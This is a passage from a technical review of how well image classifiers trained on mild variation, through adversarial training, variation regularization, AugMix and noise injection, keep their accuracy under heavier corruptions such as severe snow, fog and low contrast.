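| 2/255 | 91.1 | 79.3 | 61.4 | 28.7 | 18.0 |
| 4/255 | 88.5 | 78.6 | 65.5 | 36.6 | 26.8 |
| 8/255 | 84.1 | 75.8 | 65.7 | 43.1 | 31.3 |

Some robustness carries over to attacks stronger than those used in training. Against an attack at 8/255, a network trained at 4/255 reaches about 85% of the accuracy of one trained at 8/255, under both PGD and AutoAttack. For a network trained at 1/255, the share is 48% under PGD but only 23% under AutoAttack, so testing with a weak attack can overstate how far robustness extends.

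### Training at a larger radius

The obvious remedy is to train at a larger radius. Gowal and colleagues raised the training radius by 10% and 20%, to 8.8/255 and 9.6/255, and kept the test radius at 8/255. Robust accuracy rose from 50.8% to 51.7% and 51.8%, respectively. With 500,000 extra unlabelled images, robust accuracy rose only from 58.4% to 58.7% and 58.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 90.9% to 90.2% and 89.4%. With TRADES, a variant that penalizes differences between the predictions for clean and altered images, the larger radii raised robust accuracy by up to 0.9 points without the extra images and lowered it by up to 0.8 points with them.

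These tests all use attacks within the training range, and they show a small benefit from training on attacks slightly stronger than those expected at test time. This fits a theorem in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) that robustness on test images generally requires a larger attack budget in training than at test time. A developer who has only light snow to train on cannot leave such a margin for heavier snow.

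Larger increases in the training radius substantially reduce clean accuracy. In *SORA* (2026), which proposes a faster form of adversarial training, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 87.9% to 67.7% as the training radius rose from 4/255 to 16/255. Accuracy under attacks of the same radius as in training fell from 66.9% to 27.1%.

In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) compared four existing methods at training perturbation bounds of 8/255 and 16/255. FAT stops its search for adversarial images early, and AWP adds harmful changes to the network's weights as well as to the image.

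| Method | Clean, trained at 8/255 | Clean, trained at 16/255 | Attacked at 16/255, trained at 8/255 | Attacked at 16/255, trained at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 81.1 | 64.9 | 15.8 | 26.7 |
| FAT | 84.4 | 75.3 | 15.2 | 22.9 |
| TRADES | 80.5 | 75.3 | 19.3 | 10.1 |
| AWP | 80.5 | 71.6 | 19.7 | 15.9 |

With TRADES and AWP, training at the larger radius made the network less robust even to attacks of that size. Addepalli and colleagues attribute the drop in clean accuracy to images whose true label changes. At 16/255, an attack can make a frog look partly like a deer, but ordinary training still labels the image "frog". Low-contrast images are the most vulnerable because smaller changes can make them look like another class. At 32/255, so many images change class that Addepalli and colleagues consider robustness at that radius practically irrelevant. A brightness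 shift of 0.1 needs a ball of radius 25.5/255, which is between these two values. On CIFAR-10, then, a ball large enough for a mild brightness shift probably also contains images that belong to another class.

Their own method trains normally up to 12/255 and then alternates between two kinds of altered image:

- For images that may have changed class, the target is a blend of the network's predictions for the clean image and for a more strongly attacked copy. The network no longer has to insist on the original label.
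- For images that should keep their class, the search raises the loss while also keeping the altered image visually similar to the original, as judged by a learned measure of perceptual distance.

The method reached 80.2% accuracy on clean images and 22.1% under AutoAttack at 16/255, compared with 80.5% and 19.2% for AWP. Removing both special treatments raised accuracy slightly under a 16/255 attack but lowered clean accuracy by three points. The test at 16/255 is again within the training range, since training reached that radius. On natural corruptions, a larger network trained with the method averaged 76.8% on CIFAR-10, only one point above AWP, but led by four points on CIFAR-100.

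### Limiting how much the features vary

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, treat the beyond-range case directly. Let $S(x)$ be the set of altered images that training may use and $T(x)$ a strictly larger set that the attacker may use. If $L_S$ and $L_T$ are the expected worst-case losses over the two sets, and $\hat{L}_S$ is the worst-case loss measured on the training images, the gap between what the developer measures and what the attacker can achieve splits into two parts:

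$$L_T - \hat{L}_S = (L_T - L_S) + (L_S - \hat{L}_S)$$

The second part is ordinary error from having limited training data. The first comes from the stronger attack. To bound it, Dai and colleagues split the network into a feature extractor $h$ and a final classifier, and define the variation of the features as

$$V(h, T) = \mathbb{E}_x \max_{x_1, x_2 \in T(x)} \lVert h(x_1) - h(x_2) \rVert_2$$

The clean image belongs to both sets, so its loss is at most the worst loss in $S(x)$. The features of the worst image in $T(x)$ can differ from those of the clean image by no more than the largest feature difference in that set. If the final classifier magnifies differences by at most $\sigma_G$, and the loss magnifies them by at most $\rho$, then

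$$L_T - L_S \le \rho\,\sigma_G\,V(h, T)$$

The developer cannot compute $V(h,T)$ without knowing the stronger attack, but may be able to bound it using $V(h,S)$. For a linear feature extractor, doubling the radius doubles the variation. For ResNet-18, Dai and colleagues measured 315 snapshots from training and found that a linear function of the variation at 8/255, with a fairly small slope, bounded the variation at 16/255. This approach does not work with standard training, because $S(x)$ then contains only the clean image and $V(h,S)$ is zero for every network.

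Variation regularization adds $\lambda$ times the largest feature difference within $S(x)$ to the adversarial training loss. The next table shows accuracy, in per cent, before and after adding it to training at 8/255.

| Network and dataset | $\lambda$ | Clean | AutoAttack at 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 82.8 → 72.9 | 28.1 → 33.7 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 0.7 | 85.9 → 72.7 | 28.7 → 35.1 |
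| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 79.7 → 77.8 | 26.1 → 28.4 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.2 | 54.9 → 49.0 | 12.6 → 16.5 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNette | 0.1 | 80.6 → 78.0 | 32.4 → 35.6 |

This test truly goes beyond the training range, and accuracy on it improved in every row. When $\lambda$ is large, however, clean accuracy drops sharply. ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 loses ten points on clean images and gains less than six under attack. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the gains slightly exceed the losses. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds can be loose and that the method slows training.

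The theorem does not require $S$ and $T$ to be pixel-wise balls. A developer could instead penalize the largest feature difference between two settings of a snow generator. This penalty's benefit in a blizzard would depend on the variation in heavy snow keeping some fixed relation to the variation in light snow. There is less reason to expect that once flakes start to cover the sign.

### One network for many attack strengths

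Hou and Liu propose a network that takes the attack radius as an extra input and uses it to rescale its internal features. They train it at 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8/255 together and report that it generalizes to "unseen" radii of 3, 5, 6 and 7/255. At 7/255 the network reaches 51.4% under PGD, compared with 48.7% for ordinary adversarial training at 8/255. These results are evidence of interpolation rather than extrapolation, because the unseen radii all lie inside the training range and the main experiments test nothing above 8/255.

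The in-range results are also weaker than they appear. Hou and Liu write that their network matches or beats the best baseline under all three attacks they use, but under AutoAttack at 8/255 it scores 25.3%, while ordinary adversarial training scores 31.3%. With the larger WideResNet-28-10, the figures are 24.5% and 37.5%. The baseline could be stronger, since Gowal and colleagues reached 50.8% with the same architecture under a comparable set of attacks. They used much stronger weight decay, which discourages large weights, and kept the version of the network that did best on validation images.

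A simple test of whether the network extrapolates would be to evaluate it at 12/255, with the input either left at 8/255 or raised to 12/255. In practice, the network would also need a way to estimate the attack strength, which Hou and Liu leave to future work.

### Fog, contrast and image frequencies

In 2019, Ford and colleagues used CIFAR-10-C to test how four networks handle natural corruptions. One network had standard training, one had adversarial training, and two were trained on images with added Gaussian noise. The noise strength for each training image was a random value between 0 and a maximum, which was 0.1 for one network and 0.4 for the other.

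| Corruption | Level | Standard | Adversarial | Noise up to 0.1 | Noise up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 1 | 94.9 | 86.8 | 91.5 | 78.9 |
| Fog | 3 | 94.0 | 79.2 | 77.9 | 52.0 |
| Fog | 5 | 76.6 | 44.2 | 38.0 | 24.0 |
| Contrast | 1 | 94.7 | 86.7 | 90.5 | 76.5 |
| Contrast | 3 | 93.7 | 82.1 | 63.7 | 36.5 |
| Contrast | 5 | 85.7 | 55.3 | 19.4 | 18.0 |

Adversarial training lowers accuracy by about eight points at level 1 of either fog or contrast corruption, but by 32 points in the heaviest fog and 30 at the lowest contrast. None of these networks trained on fog, so fog is an unseen kind of variation for them. Even so, the growing loss matters for severe weather, because testing only at mild levels would have missed most of it.

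Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, offer an explanation based on frequencies. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies carry gradual changes, such as overall brightness, and high frequencies carry fine detail. Random noise contains far more high-frequency content than natural images do, while fog and contrast changes mostly alter low frequencies. Yin and colleagues argue that adversarial training and noise training make a network rely on low frequencies and ignore high ones, so its accuracy drops when the low frequencies change.

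One test added a single wave pattern at a time to the images. The standard network was sensitive to nearly all frequencies except the lowest, while the other two networks resisted high frequencies much better and the lowest slightly worse. When the added noise came from a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the standard network made less than half as many errors as the others.

Yin and colleagues also found a limit to this explanation. Training a network on random noise with the same frequency content as fog lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C fog from 96.1% to 90.9% at level 1 and from 74.3% to 46.3% at level 5. Matching the frequencies of a variation is therefore not enough to prepare a network for it. Yin and colleagues suggest that networks cannot easily learn to ignore low frequencies because natural images carry so much of their information there.

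Reduced contrast may also help explain the steep losses at level 5. If a corruption shrinks all differences between pixels to 15% of their size, an edge of 50/255 becomes one of 7.5/255. An attack at 8/255 can erase such an edge, so adversarial training discourages the network from relying on it. This explanation fits the observation by Addepalli and colleagues that small changes can alter the class of low-contrast images.

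Adversarial training does not always reduce accuracy in fog. On CURE-TSR, where the networks also trained on labelled images of mild haze, it did about as well as standard training, or better, at level 5.

### Evidence from newer networks

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L, a modern convolutional network, with 78.8% accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs and 60.1% under AutoAttack. Adversarial training has scaled to large images, but accuracy under attack is not evidence of accuracy in fog.

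Severe fog and low contrast remain hard for transformers with standard training. In *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026), the accuracy of DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, falls from 68.0% at the first severity level of fog to 38.3% at the fifth, and from 72.3% to 19.5% for contrast. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) compares adversarially trained networks at each severity level of CIFAR-10-C, but its chart averages 19 corruptions, so accuracy gains on noise could hide losses on fog.

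The frequency explanation may also need revision for transformers. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) found that attacks on vision transformers work mainly through low and middle frequencies. Adversarial training might therefore make a transformer more resistant to some low-frequency changes, and it could reduce accuracy in fog less than it did for the networks of 2019. Testing an adversarially trained transformer on fog and contrast at all five severity levels would show whether it does.

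### Where adversarial training helps

The same CIFAR-10-C tests provide the strongest evidence for adversarial training. The table gives the accuracy Ford and colleagues measured, averaged over five severity levels.

| Corruption | Standard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 82.8 |
| Speckle noise | 62.8 | 81.8 |
| Impulse noise | 53.3 | 68.8 |
| Glass blur | 51.1 | 80.2 |
| Gaussian blur | 75.3 | 82.1 |
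| Motion blur | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| Defocus blur | 85.5 | 83.5 |
| Snow | 83.3 | 82.6 |

Gains of 15 to 29 points on noise and glass blur are large for a method that uses neither in training. They also match the geometric argument, at least for noise. Results on snow barely change, so they give little reason to use adversarial training for heavy snow.

Whether adversarial training helps overall depends on the measure. Yin and colleagues report that it gives higher average accuracy than standard training (81% against 77%) but a worse mean corruption error (108 against 100). Mean corruption error is calculated here relative to the standard network, so it gives great weight to corruptions that this network handles well. In fog, for example, adversarial training raises the error rate from 10% to 27%.

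Other studies disagree about the overall effect. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that ordinary adversarial training can strongly reduce robustness on ImageNet-C, again especially on the fog and contrast corruptions. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) found that adversarial training with a well-chosen radius improves accuracy and calibration, and beats simple training with Gaussian noise. Noise training can overfit to the single noise strength it uses, which the paper calls $\sigma$-overfitting.

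The radius should therefore be tuned, since the usual 8/255 comes from research on attacks, not weather. A developer with mild snow images can choose the radius by testing candidates on a severity level held out from the training data, and should include zero among them. Adversarial training can also be combined with other methods. The 2021 study found that its gains add to those from AugMix and several other kinds of data augmentation.

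## Data augmentation under stronger variation

Data augmentation, like adversarial training, can work without pictures of snow, but it changes the training images much more. Rotating a sign by 15 degrees usually takes the image far outside a pixel-wise ball of radius 8/255. A developer can write a transformation that imitates the expected test conditions, or apply a mixture of unrelated transformations, as AugMix does, and hope that the resulting robustness extends to snow.

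### How AugMix alters an image

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, start from nine simple operations. Five are geometric, such as rotation, and four change colours, such as posterizing, which reduces the number of colour levels. AugMix produces an altered image in three steps:

1. Make three copies of the image and put each through its own chain of one to three randomly chosen operations, with random strengths where the operation allows it.
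2. Draw three random weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ that add up to 1, and use them to average the copies pixel by pixel.
3. Draw a random number $m$ between 0 and 1, and blend the average with the original image.

If $c_i$ is the $i$-th chain, the result is

$$x_{\mathrm{mix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\, c_i(x)$$

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.2 in the original and 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8 in the three copies. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 0.44. With $m = 0.6$, the final value is 0.296.

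Long chains of operations can make an image unrealistic, so AugMix blends the result with the original to keep it recognizable. By default, the blending weight $m$ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, so the original makes up half of the blended image on average. AugMix therefore produces many mild changes and few severe ones.

Training uses the original and two altered versions of each image. Write $p$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the classifier's predicted probabilities on the three images, and $M$ for their average. The loss is

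$$\ell(x, y; w) + \lambda \cdot \tfrac{1}{3}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, M) + \mathrm{KL}(p_1 \,\|\, M) + \mathrm{KL}(p_2 \,\|\, M)\big]$$

The bracket multiplied by one third is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the three predictions agree. If there are two possible signs, and the classifier gives "stop" a probability of 0.9 on the original and one altered version but 0.3 on the other, the divergence is 0.19. The loss uses the correct label only for the original image, whereas MDA, which trains on random draws from a learned generator, applies the label to every altered copy.

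Hendrycks and colleagues measured the contribution of each part of AugMix by training a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Its average error on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C was 26.9% with standard training and 17.0% with a single random chain per image. Blending several chains lowered the error to 13.1%, and adding the consistency loss lowered it further to 11.2%. Most of the gain came from the variety of the training images. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues left out the consistency loss, but this probably does not fully explain AugMix's very low accuracy in heavy CURE-TSR rain.

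### Augmenting with the tested distortion

Hendrycks and colleagues removed the contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness operations from AugMix's augmentation set because these overlap with the corruptions in ImageNet-C, and they also left out noise and blur. Training on the test conditions can improve scores greatly, and without these exclusions it would account for part of AugMix's results.

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained separate ResNet-50 networks, each on one type of distortion, to classify ImageNet photographs into 16 categories. Each network was more accurate on the distortion it was trained on than people who saw each image for a fifth of a second. The training improved accuracy on other distortions slightly in a few cases and lowered it in others.

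Uniform noise adds a random amount to each pixel, while salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. The two look much alike to people, but Geirhos and colleagues found that a network trained on either one scored close to chance on the other. They then trained networks on eight distortions at once, leaving out one of the two noises. These networks scored 11% to 14% on the missing noise, compared with about 6% for guessing and more than 70% for a network trained on that noise.

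These networks were trained at the same distortion strengths that Geirhos and colleagues used in testing, so the experiment tests unseen kinds of variation, not stronger degrees. It still shows that two distortions that seem to a person to be the same kind may not be for a network. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that is closer to the severity problem. In 2016, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich found that training on some blurs can fail to prepare a network for the same type of blur at other settings.

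Training on known corruptions sometimes helps with unseen ones, as it did in Wong and Kolter's experiment, where some of the unseen corruptions resembled those in training. A measure of resemblance that does not rely on human visual judgment could help explain why the two experiments had such different results.

### Similarity between augmentations and corruptions

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, developed such a measure from a network's own features. Let $h(x)$ be the output of the last hidden layer of a network trained on ordinary images. They describe a transformation $t$ by the average change it makes to those features:

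$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(t(x)) - h(x)\big]$$

They then draw a large set $A$ of transformations from an augmentation method and find the one closest to the average effect of the corruption $c$:

$$d = \min_{a \in A} \big\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)] \big\rVert$$

The measure uses the closest transformation because a network can learn from rare examples. To show this, Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise (salt-and-pepper noise) and motion blur, then tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low until almost none of the training images contained that noise. The distance between the average training transformation and the average corruption grew steadily as the share of noisy images fell, so it predicted the error poorly.

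In their main experiment, Mintun and colleagues trained a network with each of the 512 subsets of AugMix's nine operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between error and the distance from augmentation to corruption was above 0.6, so networks trained with augmentations closer to a corruption generally made fewer errors on it. Brightness was an exception, and they suggest this is because it varies so much between photographs that the features they used represent it badly.

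Some augmentations resemble test corruptions in ways that are easy to miss. AugMix contains no blur, but averaging an image with sideways-shifted copies of itself looks much like motion blur, and including these shifts brought the augmentation much closer to that corruption. Including solarizing, which inverts bright pixels, brought it much closer to impulse noise. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the test corruptions by name, but this does not remove everything that resembles them.

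Mintun and colleagues also built new benchmarks from corruptions far from the original ones in feature space. Methods designed for robustness did significantly worse on these benchmarks, although some still beat standard training. A good score on ImageNet-C is therefore weak evidence of robustness to corruptions unlike any in the benchmark or the augmentation.

### What similarity implies for heavier snow

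Suppose a classifier trains on snow at levels 0 to 2, and each further level moves the features farther in roughly the same direction. The training images closest to level 5 are then those at level 2, and the distance from them grows with every level above 2. Based on the similarity finding, we would expect error to rise too, even though the classifier has trained on snow.

It also suggests that a few training images near level 5 may be enough to remedy the problem, and that they need not contain realistic snow as long as they affect the network's features similarly. A developer could apply unusually strong transformations to a small percentage of the images and mild ones to the rest. This fits the earlier result that a high maximum strength helps when training draws the strength at random but hurts when the strength is fixed.

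This prediction goes beyond what Mintun and colleagues tested. They computed distances at each severity level but averaged the distances and errors across levels before looking for a correlation. They looked for it across different augmentation methods on one corruption, and the relationship might be different for one method across severities. In very heavy snow, the features of a network trained on clear images might also stop changing in any informative way. Researchers could check this with the same procedure by reporting the correlation at each severity level.

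A developer who has no blizzard images can instead compute the distance from the training images to images of the heaviest real snow available. If AugMix images are no closer to those snow images than ordinary clear images are, there is little reason to expect AugMix to help in heavier snow.

Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, instead emphasize how close augmented images are to the originals. They prove that if an augmentation covers a small ball around each image, training leads to weights in a flatter region of the loss, where small changes to the weights affect the loss less. On CIFAR-100, AugMix produces many images close to the originals, while two methods based on image generators produce almost none.

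Their bound on the test error offers no reassurance about a blizzard, however. One of its terms is half of

$$\mathrm{Div}(\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{T}) = 2\sup_A \big|\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(A) - \mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{T}}(A)\big|$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of the original training images, $\mathcal{T}$ is the test distribution, and the supremum is over all sets of images $A$. If every test image shows a blizzard and no training image does, choosing $A$ as the set of blizzard images gives a difference of 1. Half of the divergence is then also 1, so the bound allows an error rate of 100%. Augmentation cannot reduce this term because it depends only on the original images.

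### Beyond-range tests from 2026

Masking, noise and blur are easy to test beyond the training range because a program can produce them at any strength. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos, 2026) starts with two copies of a vision transformer pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet photographs. One copy, the teacher, receives clean photographs and stays fixed. The other, the student, receives distorted versions and learns to produce the same internal features as the teacher and attend to the same parts of the image. Alexis and colleagues then fine-tune the student on distorted images with labels from 100 ImageNet categories.

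The baseline for the student is a transformer that starts from the same weights but has only the labelled fine-tuning. The table shows accuracy in per cent when training and testing use the same strength.

| Distortion | Fine-tuning only | With a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of pixels masked | 82.9 | 85.4 |
| 90% of pixels masked | 78.3 | 81.9 |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 0.3$ | 87.5 | 88.8 |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 82.6 | 84.6 |
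| Gaussian blur, kernel size 21 | 87.5 | 89.1 |
| Gaussian blur, kernel size 37 | 80.1 | 83.9 |

Alexis and colleagues also tested the networks trained at 90% masking, $\sigma = 0.5$ and kernel size 37 on distortions stronger than those used in training. Both networks became less accurate, but the one with a teacher stayed ahead for all three distortions. They plot these results but give exact figures only for strengths within the training range, where the network with a teacher leads by two to four points at the strongest setting.

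The lead shows that networks trained on the same distortion at the same strength can still perform differently when the distortion is stronger. The teacher may not be the only cause, because the student also trains on distorted images for 25 extra passes through the data. Geirhos and colleagues noticed that longer training helped on heavy distortions, so a fairer baseline would get the same total training as the student.

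Such a method could be applied to snow wherever the same scene is available in clear and snowy versions, as in CURE-TSR. The teacher would process the clear image of a sign and the student the snowy one. However, Alexis and colleagues train a separate network for each distortion, and a car would need a single network that handles all of them.

Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, alternate between training on clean and noisy images. In their main experiments, one pass through noisy images follows every five passes through clean ones. During the noisy passes they rescale the weight updates so that a sudden rise in the loss does not undo earlier learning. The next table gives a vision transformer's percentage error rate, averaged over the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C.

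| Severity level | Standard | Standard + Gaussian noise | AugMix | AugMix + Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.1 | 53.7 | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| 2 | 62.4 | 58.8 | 54.5 | 53.2 |
| 3 | 69.2 | 65.5 | 61.2 | 59.4 |
| 4 | 76.5 | 73.2 | 69.5 | 67.4 |
| 5 | 82.1 | 79.6 | 76.8 | 74.7 |

Training with noise lowers the error at every severity level. When added to AugMix, it lowers the error by a further 0.8 points at level 1, rising to 2.1 at levels 4 and 5, but without AugMix its benefit is smallest at level 5. AugMix alone lowers the error relative to standard training by 7.2 points at level 1, a maximum of 8.0 at level 3, and 5.3 at level 5.

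None of ImageNet-C's five severity levels clearly exceeds the training range. Most of its corruptions, such as snow and blur, are of kinds not seen in training, whatever their level. Only the noise corruptions are of a kind seen in training, and the training noise was already strong. At the study's highest setting, impulse noise replaced 65% of pixel values. Wiemann and colleagues do not show that ImageNet-C's noise is ever stronger than the training noise.

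The study does show a way to avoid a known drawback of noise training. Ford and colleagues found that networks trained continually on Gaussian noise lost much of their accuracy in fog. With occasional noise in training, the transformer's average error in fog fell from 70.7% to 67.3%, and its error at reduced contrast fell from 81.8% to 79.3%. The passes without noise may preserve features that constant noise would suppress. When Wiemann and colleagues used Gaussian noise in every pass on CIFAR-100, the error on clean images rose from 25.7% to 43.4%.

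Their results for ResNet-50 are harder to trust. With standard training, its average error on ImageNet-C is 89.1%, while Hendrycks and colleagues give 64% as typical of modern networks. Its error rises from 25.8% on clean images to 82.6% at the mildest severity level. Something in the training or image preparation probably made this network unusually fragile, so its small gains from noise may not carry over to a normal one.

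### The disputed AugMix baseline

In the ImageNet-C experiment by Robey and colleagues, which used 50 categories, AugMix had a top-5 accuracy of 8.3% on snow, 6.8% on contrast and 5.2% on brightness, all below the 10% expected from guessing. Top-5 accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the right label is among the five most likely.

These scores are too far below chance to be bad luck. ImageNet-C has 50 images per category at each severity level, so 50 categories provide 2,500 test images at a single level. Guessing would get about 50 of them right, give or take seven. AugMix's score of 0.56% on brightness corresponds to 14. A network that had failed to learn and always gave the same answer would score 2%.

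A mismatch between the training and test labels could produce scores this low. If a network recognises half of the images but every category is numbered wrongly in the test labels, all its correct answers count as mistakes. If its answers for the other half are spread evenly over the 49 wrong categories, some would match the wrong labels by chance, giving an accuracy of about 1%. This is speculation, but it fits the scores better than a weakness in AugMix does. AugMix does not train on the corruptions, so the same network can be used in all five tests, and its scores in fog and frost were far above chance. Robey and colleagues mention that the accuracies plummet but do not explain why.

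Hendrycks and colleagues' own results for ResNet-50 on all 1,000 ImageNet categories show no such collapse. The figures are errors as a percentage of AlexNet's error, so lower is better and they cannot be compared with accuracies.

| Corruption | Standard | AugMix |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 86 | 75 |
| Frost | 81 | 72 |
| Fog | 75 | 67 |
| Brightness | 65 | 58 |
| Contrast | 79 | 58 |

Contrast, where AugMix supposedly scored 0.72%, is the corruption in this table on which it helps most.

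Only fog and frost are left for a meaningful comparison between AugMix and MDA. On these, AugMix averages 29.3% and MDA 30.3%. This near tie is a good result for AugMix because MDA's generator had already learned each tested corruption, while AugMix is meant to work without any examples of it.

Wong and Kolter also measured little benefit from AugMix on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. However, Wiemann and colleagues came close to AugMix's published results on CIFAR-100-C, as the following error rates show.

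| Study | Test | Standard | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | CIFAR-10-C, mean of four networks | 29.0 | 12.5 |
| Wong and Kolter | CIFAR-10-C, 12 corruptions at level 5 | 33.0 | 31.2 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | CIFAR-100-C, Wide ResNet | 53.3 | 35.9 |
| Wiemann and colleagues | CIFAR-100-C, Wide ResNet | 52.6 | 36.9 |

Wong and Kolter tested only at the highest severity, which may explain some of the difference. But Hendrycks and colleagues found that AugMix improved accuracy for every corruption at every severity level, so a gain of less than two points still looks too small. Anyone who uses AugMix as a baseline should first check that their implementation reproduces a published score on a standard benchmark.

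### Choosing between hand-written and learned transformations

A hand-written transformation is enough when a formula describes the variation and has a parameter for its strength, as with brightness, blur, sensor noise and simple haze. The developer can raise the parameter to the level expected in use, so that training includes the severe conditions. The formula may still be unrealistic, and real photographs taken in mild conditions can help to check it. If mild synthetic haze does not prepare a classifier for equally mild real haze, stronger synthetic haze is a doubtful substitute for severe real haze.

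AugMix is a sensible starting point for snow and other variations that no formula describes well, because it needs no generator. A fair trial of AugMix would include the labelled photographs of light snow in the training images. None of the CURE-TSR experiments tests this combination, so the generator's advantage over it is unknown.

A learned transformation is worth using if it beats a combination of ordinary augmentations at a severity level held out from training. The case for it is strongest when the developer has many unlabelled images of mild snow but few labelled ones, because it can be learned from the unlabelled images, which ordinary augmentation cannot use. Even with the same amount of labelled data, the learned transformation in Robey's thesis helped a lot in the heaviest snow, but hardly at all in rain.

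Less work is also needed if several projects can share a generator. Robey and colleagues trained a generator on ImageNet photographs and ImageNet-C snow, then used it to train a classifier for CURE-TSR signs. With MDA, accuracy on snowy signs rose from 52.0% to 62.2%. A generator trained on the snowy signs reached 74.5%, so the ImageNet generator provided a little under half of the gain without any photographs of snowy signs.

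## When robustness can be expected to carry over to stronger variation

Classifiers trained on light snow have sometimes done well in heavy snow, but their training data did not guarantee it. Two classifiers can agree on every image at snow levels 0 to 2 and disagree on every image at level 5. They then have the same training loss and the same accuracy on held-out mild images, so a developer cannot tell from those images which one will work in heavy snow. To choose between them, the developer has to assume something about what stays the same as the snow gets heavier.

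### Why mild data cannot settle the matter

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, treat this as a problem of identifiability, meaning whether the data determine which process produced them. Take two candidate functions whose values differ by a root-mean-square amount $\varepsilon$ over the training range. A developer has $n$ measurements with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and wants to know which function they came from. For at least one of the two functions, any test gives the right answer with a probability of at most

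$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, as before. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\sigma = 1$ and 400 measurements, the limit is 54%, barely better than a coin toss. A million measurements raise it to almost 100%, so more data can separate functions that differ slightly within the range. If the functions agree exactly there, the limit is 50% however large $n$ is. The two classifiers that differ only in heavy snow are a case of exact agreement.

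Even without noise, ordinary model selection can lead to a poor choice of model. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network on $\sin x$ between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, where a polynomial of degree 9 follows the sine closely, and tested it between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. With $x$ as input, the network had an error of 0.3% within the training range and 155.9% beyond it. With $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ as inputs, the same network had an error of 0.3% in both ranges. Those inputs repeat every $2\pi$, so every test point has the same input values as a point in the training range. The researchers could supply these inputs because they already knew the function was periodic.

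In a related experiment, cross-validation within the training range selected a polynomial instead of the periodic inputs in 56 of 300 trials, while validation on a narrow strip just outside the range selected the periodic inputs every time. This supports holding out the highest training level when choosing hyperparameters. But the strip has to be wide enough for the candidates' predictions to differ, and two classifiers that behave alike at level 2 may still differ at level 5.

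### How networks continue past their data

A network's architecture also affects how it extrapolates beyond the training data. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on $x^2$ between −3 and 3. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and beyond the data it extends its last linear piece. If that piece is tangent to the curve at $x = 3$, the network predicts $6x - 9$, which gives 27 at $x = 6$ instead of 36. A network of sigmoid units, which level off at both ends, flattened out at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

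ReLU networks can extrapolate $|x|$ almost perfectly, because the function has two straight pieces and both appear in the training data. Rocha and colleagues conclude that extrapolation requires a network that can represent the true function exactly and data that distinguish it from every other function the network can represent. This criterion is too strict for a classifier, which only has to get the label right. Suppose the score for "stop" leads the next-best score by 6 points in clear weather and by 5 at level 2. As long as the lead stays above zero at level 5, the classifier gives the correct label, even if every score is wrong.

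For large inputs such as photographs, Rocha and colleagues cite a different pattern, in which predictions drift towards a constant as the inputs become less familiar. Such a classifier would end up predicting roughly how common each class is, with low confidence. The large calibration errors in the heaviest CURE-TSR snow show that confidence did not match accuracy there.

Two other studies relate predictions to the training examples. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, found that test images close to training images in a network's internal features were more likely to be classified correctly. The effect was stronger in better networks, so their advantage came from better interpolation. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, start from a theorem for training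 with very small gradient steps:

$$f(x, w_T) = f(x, w_0) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\int_0^T K_t(x, x_j)\, \frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial f}\, dt$$

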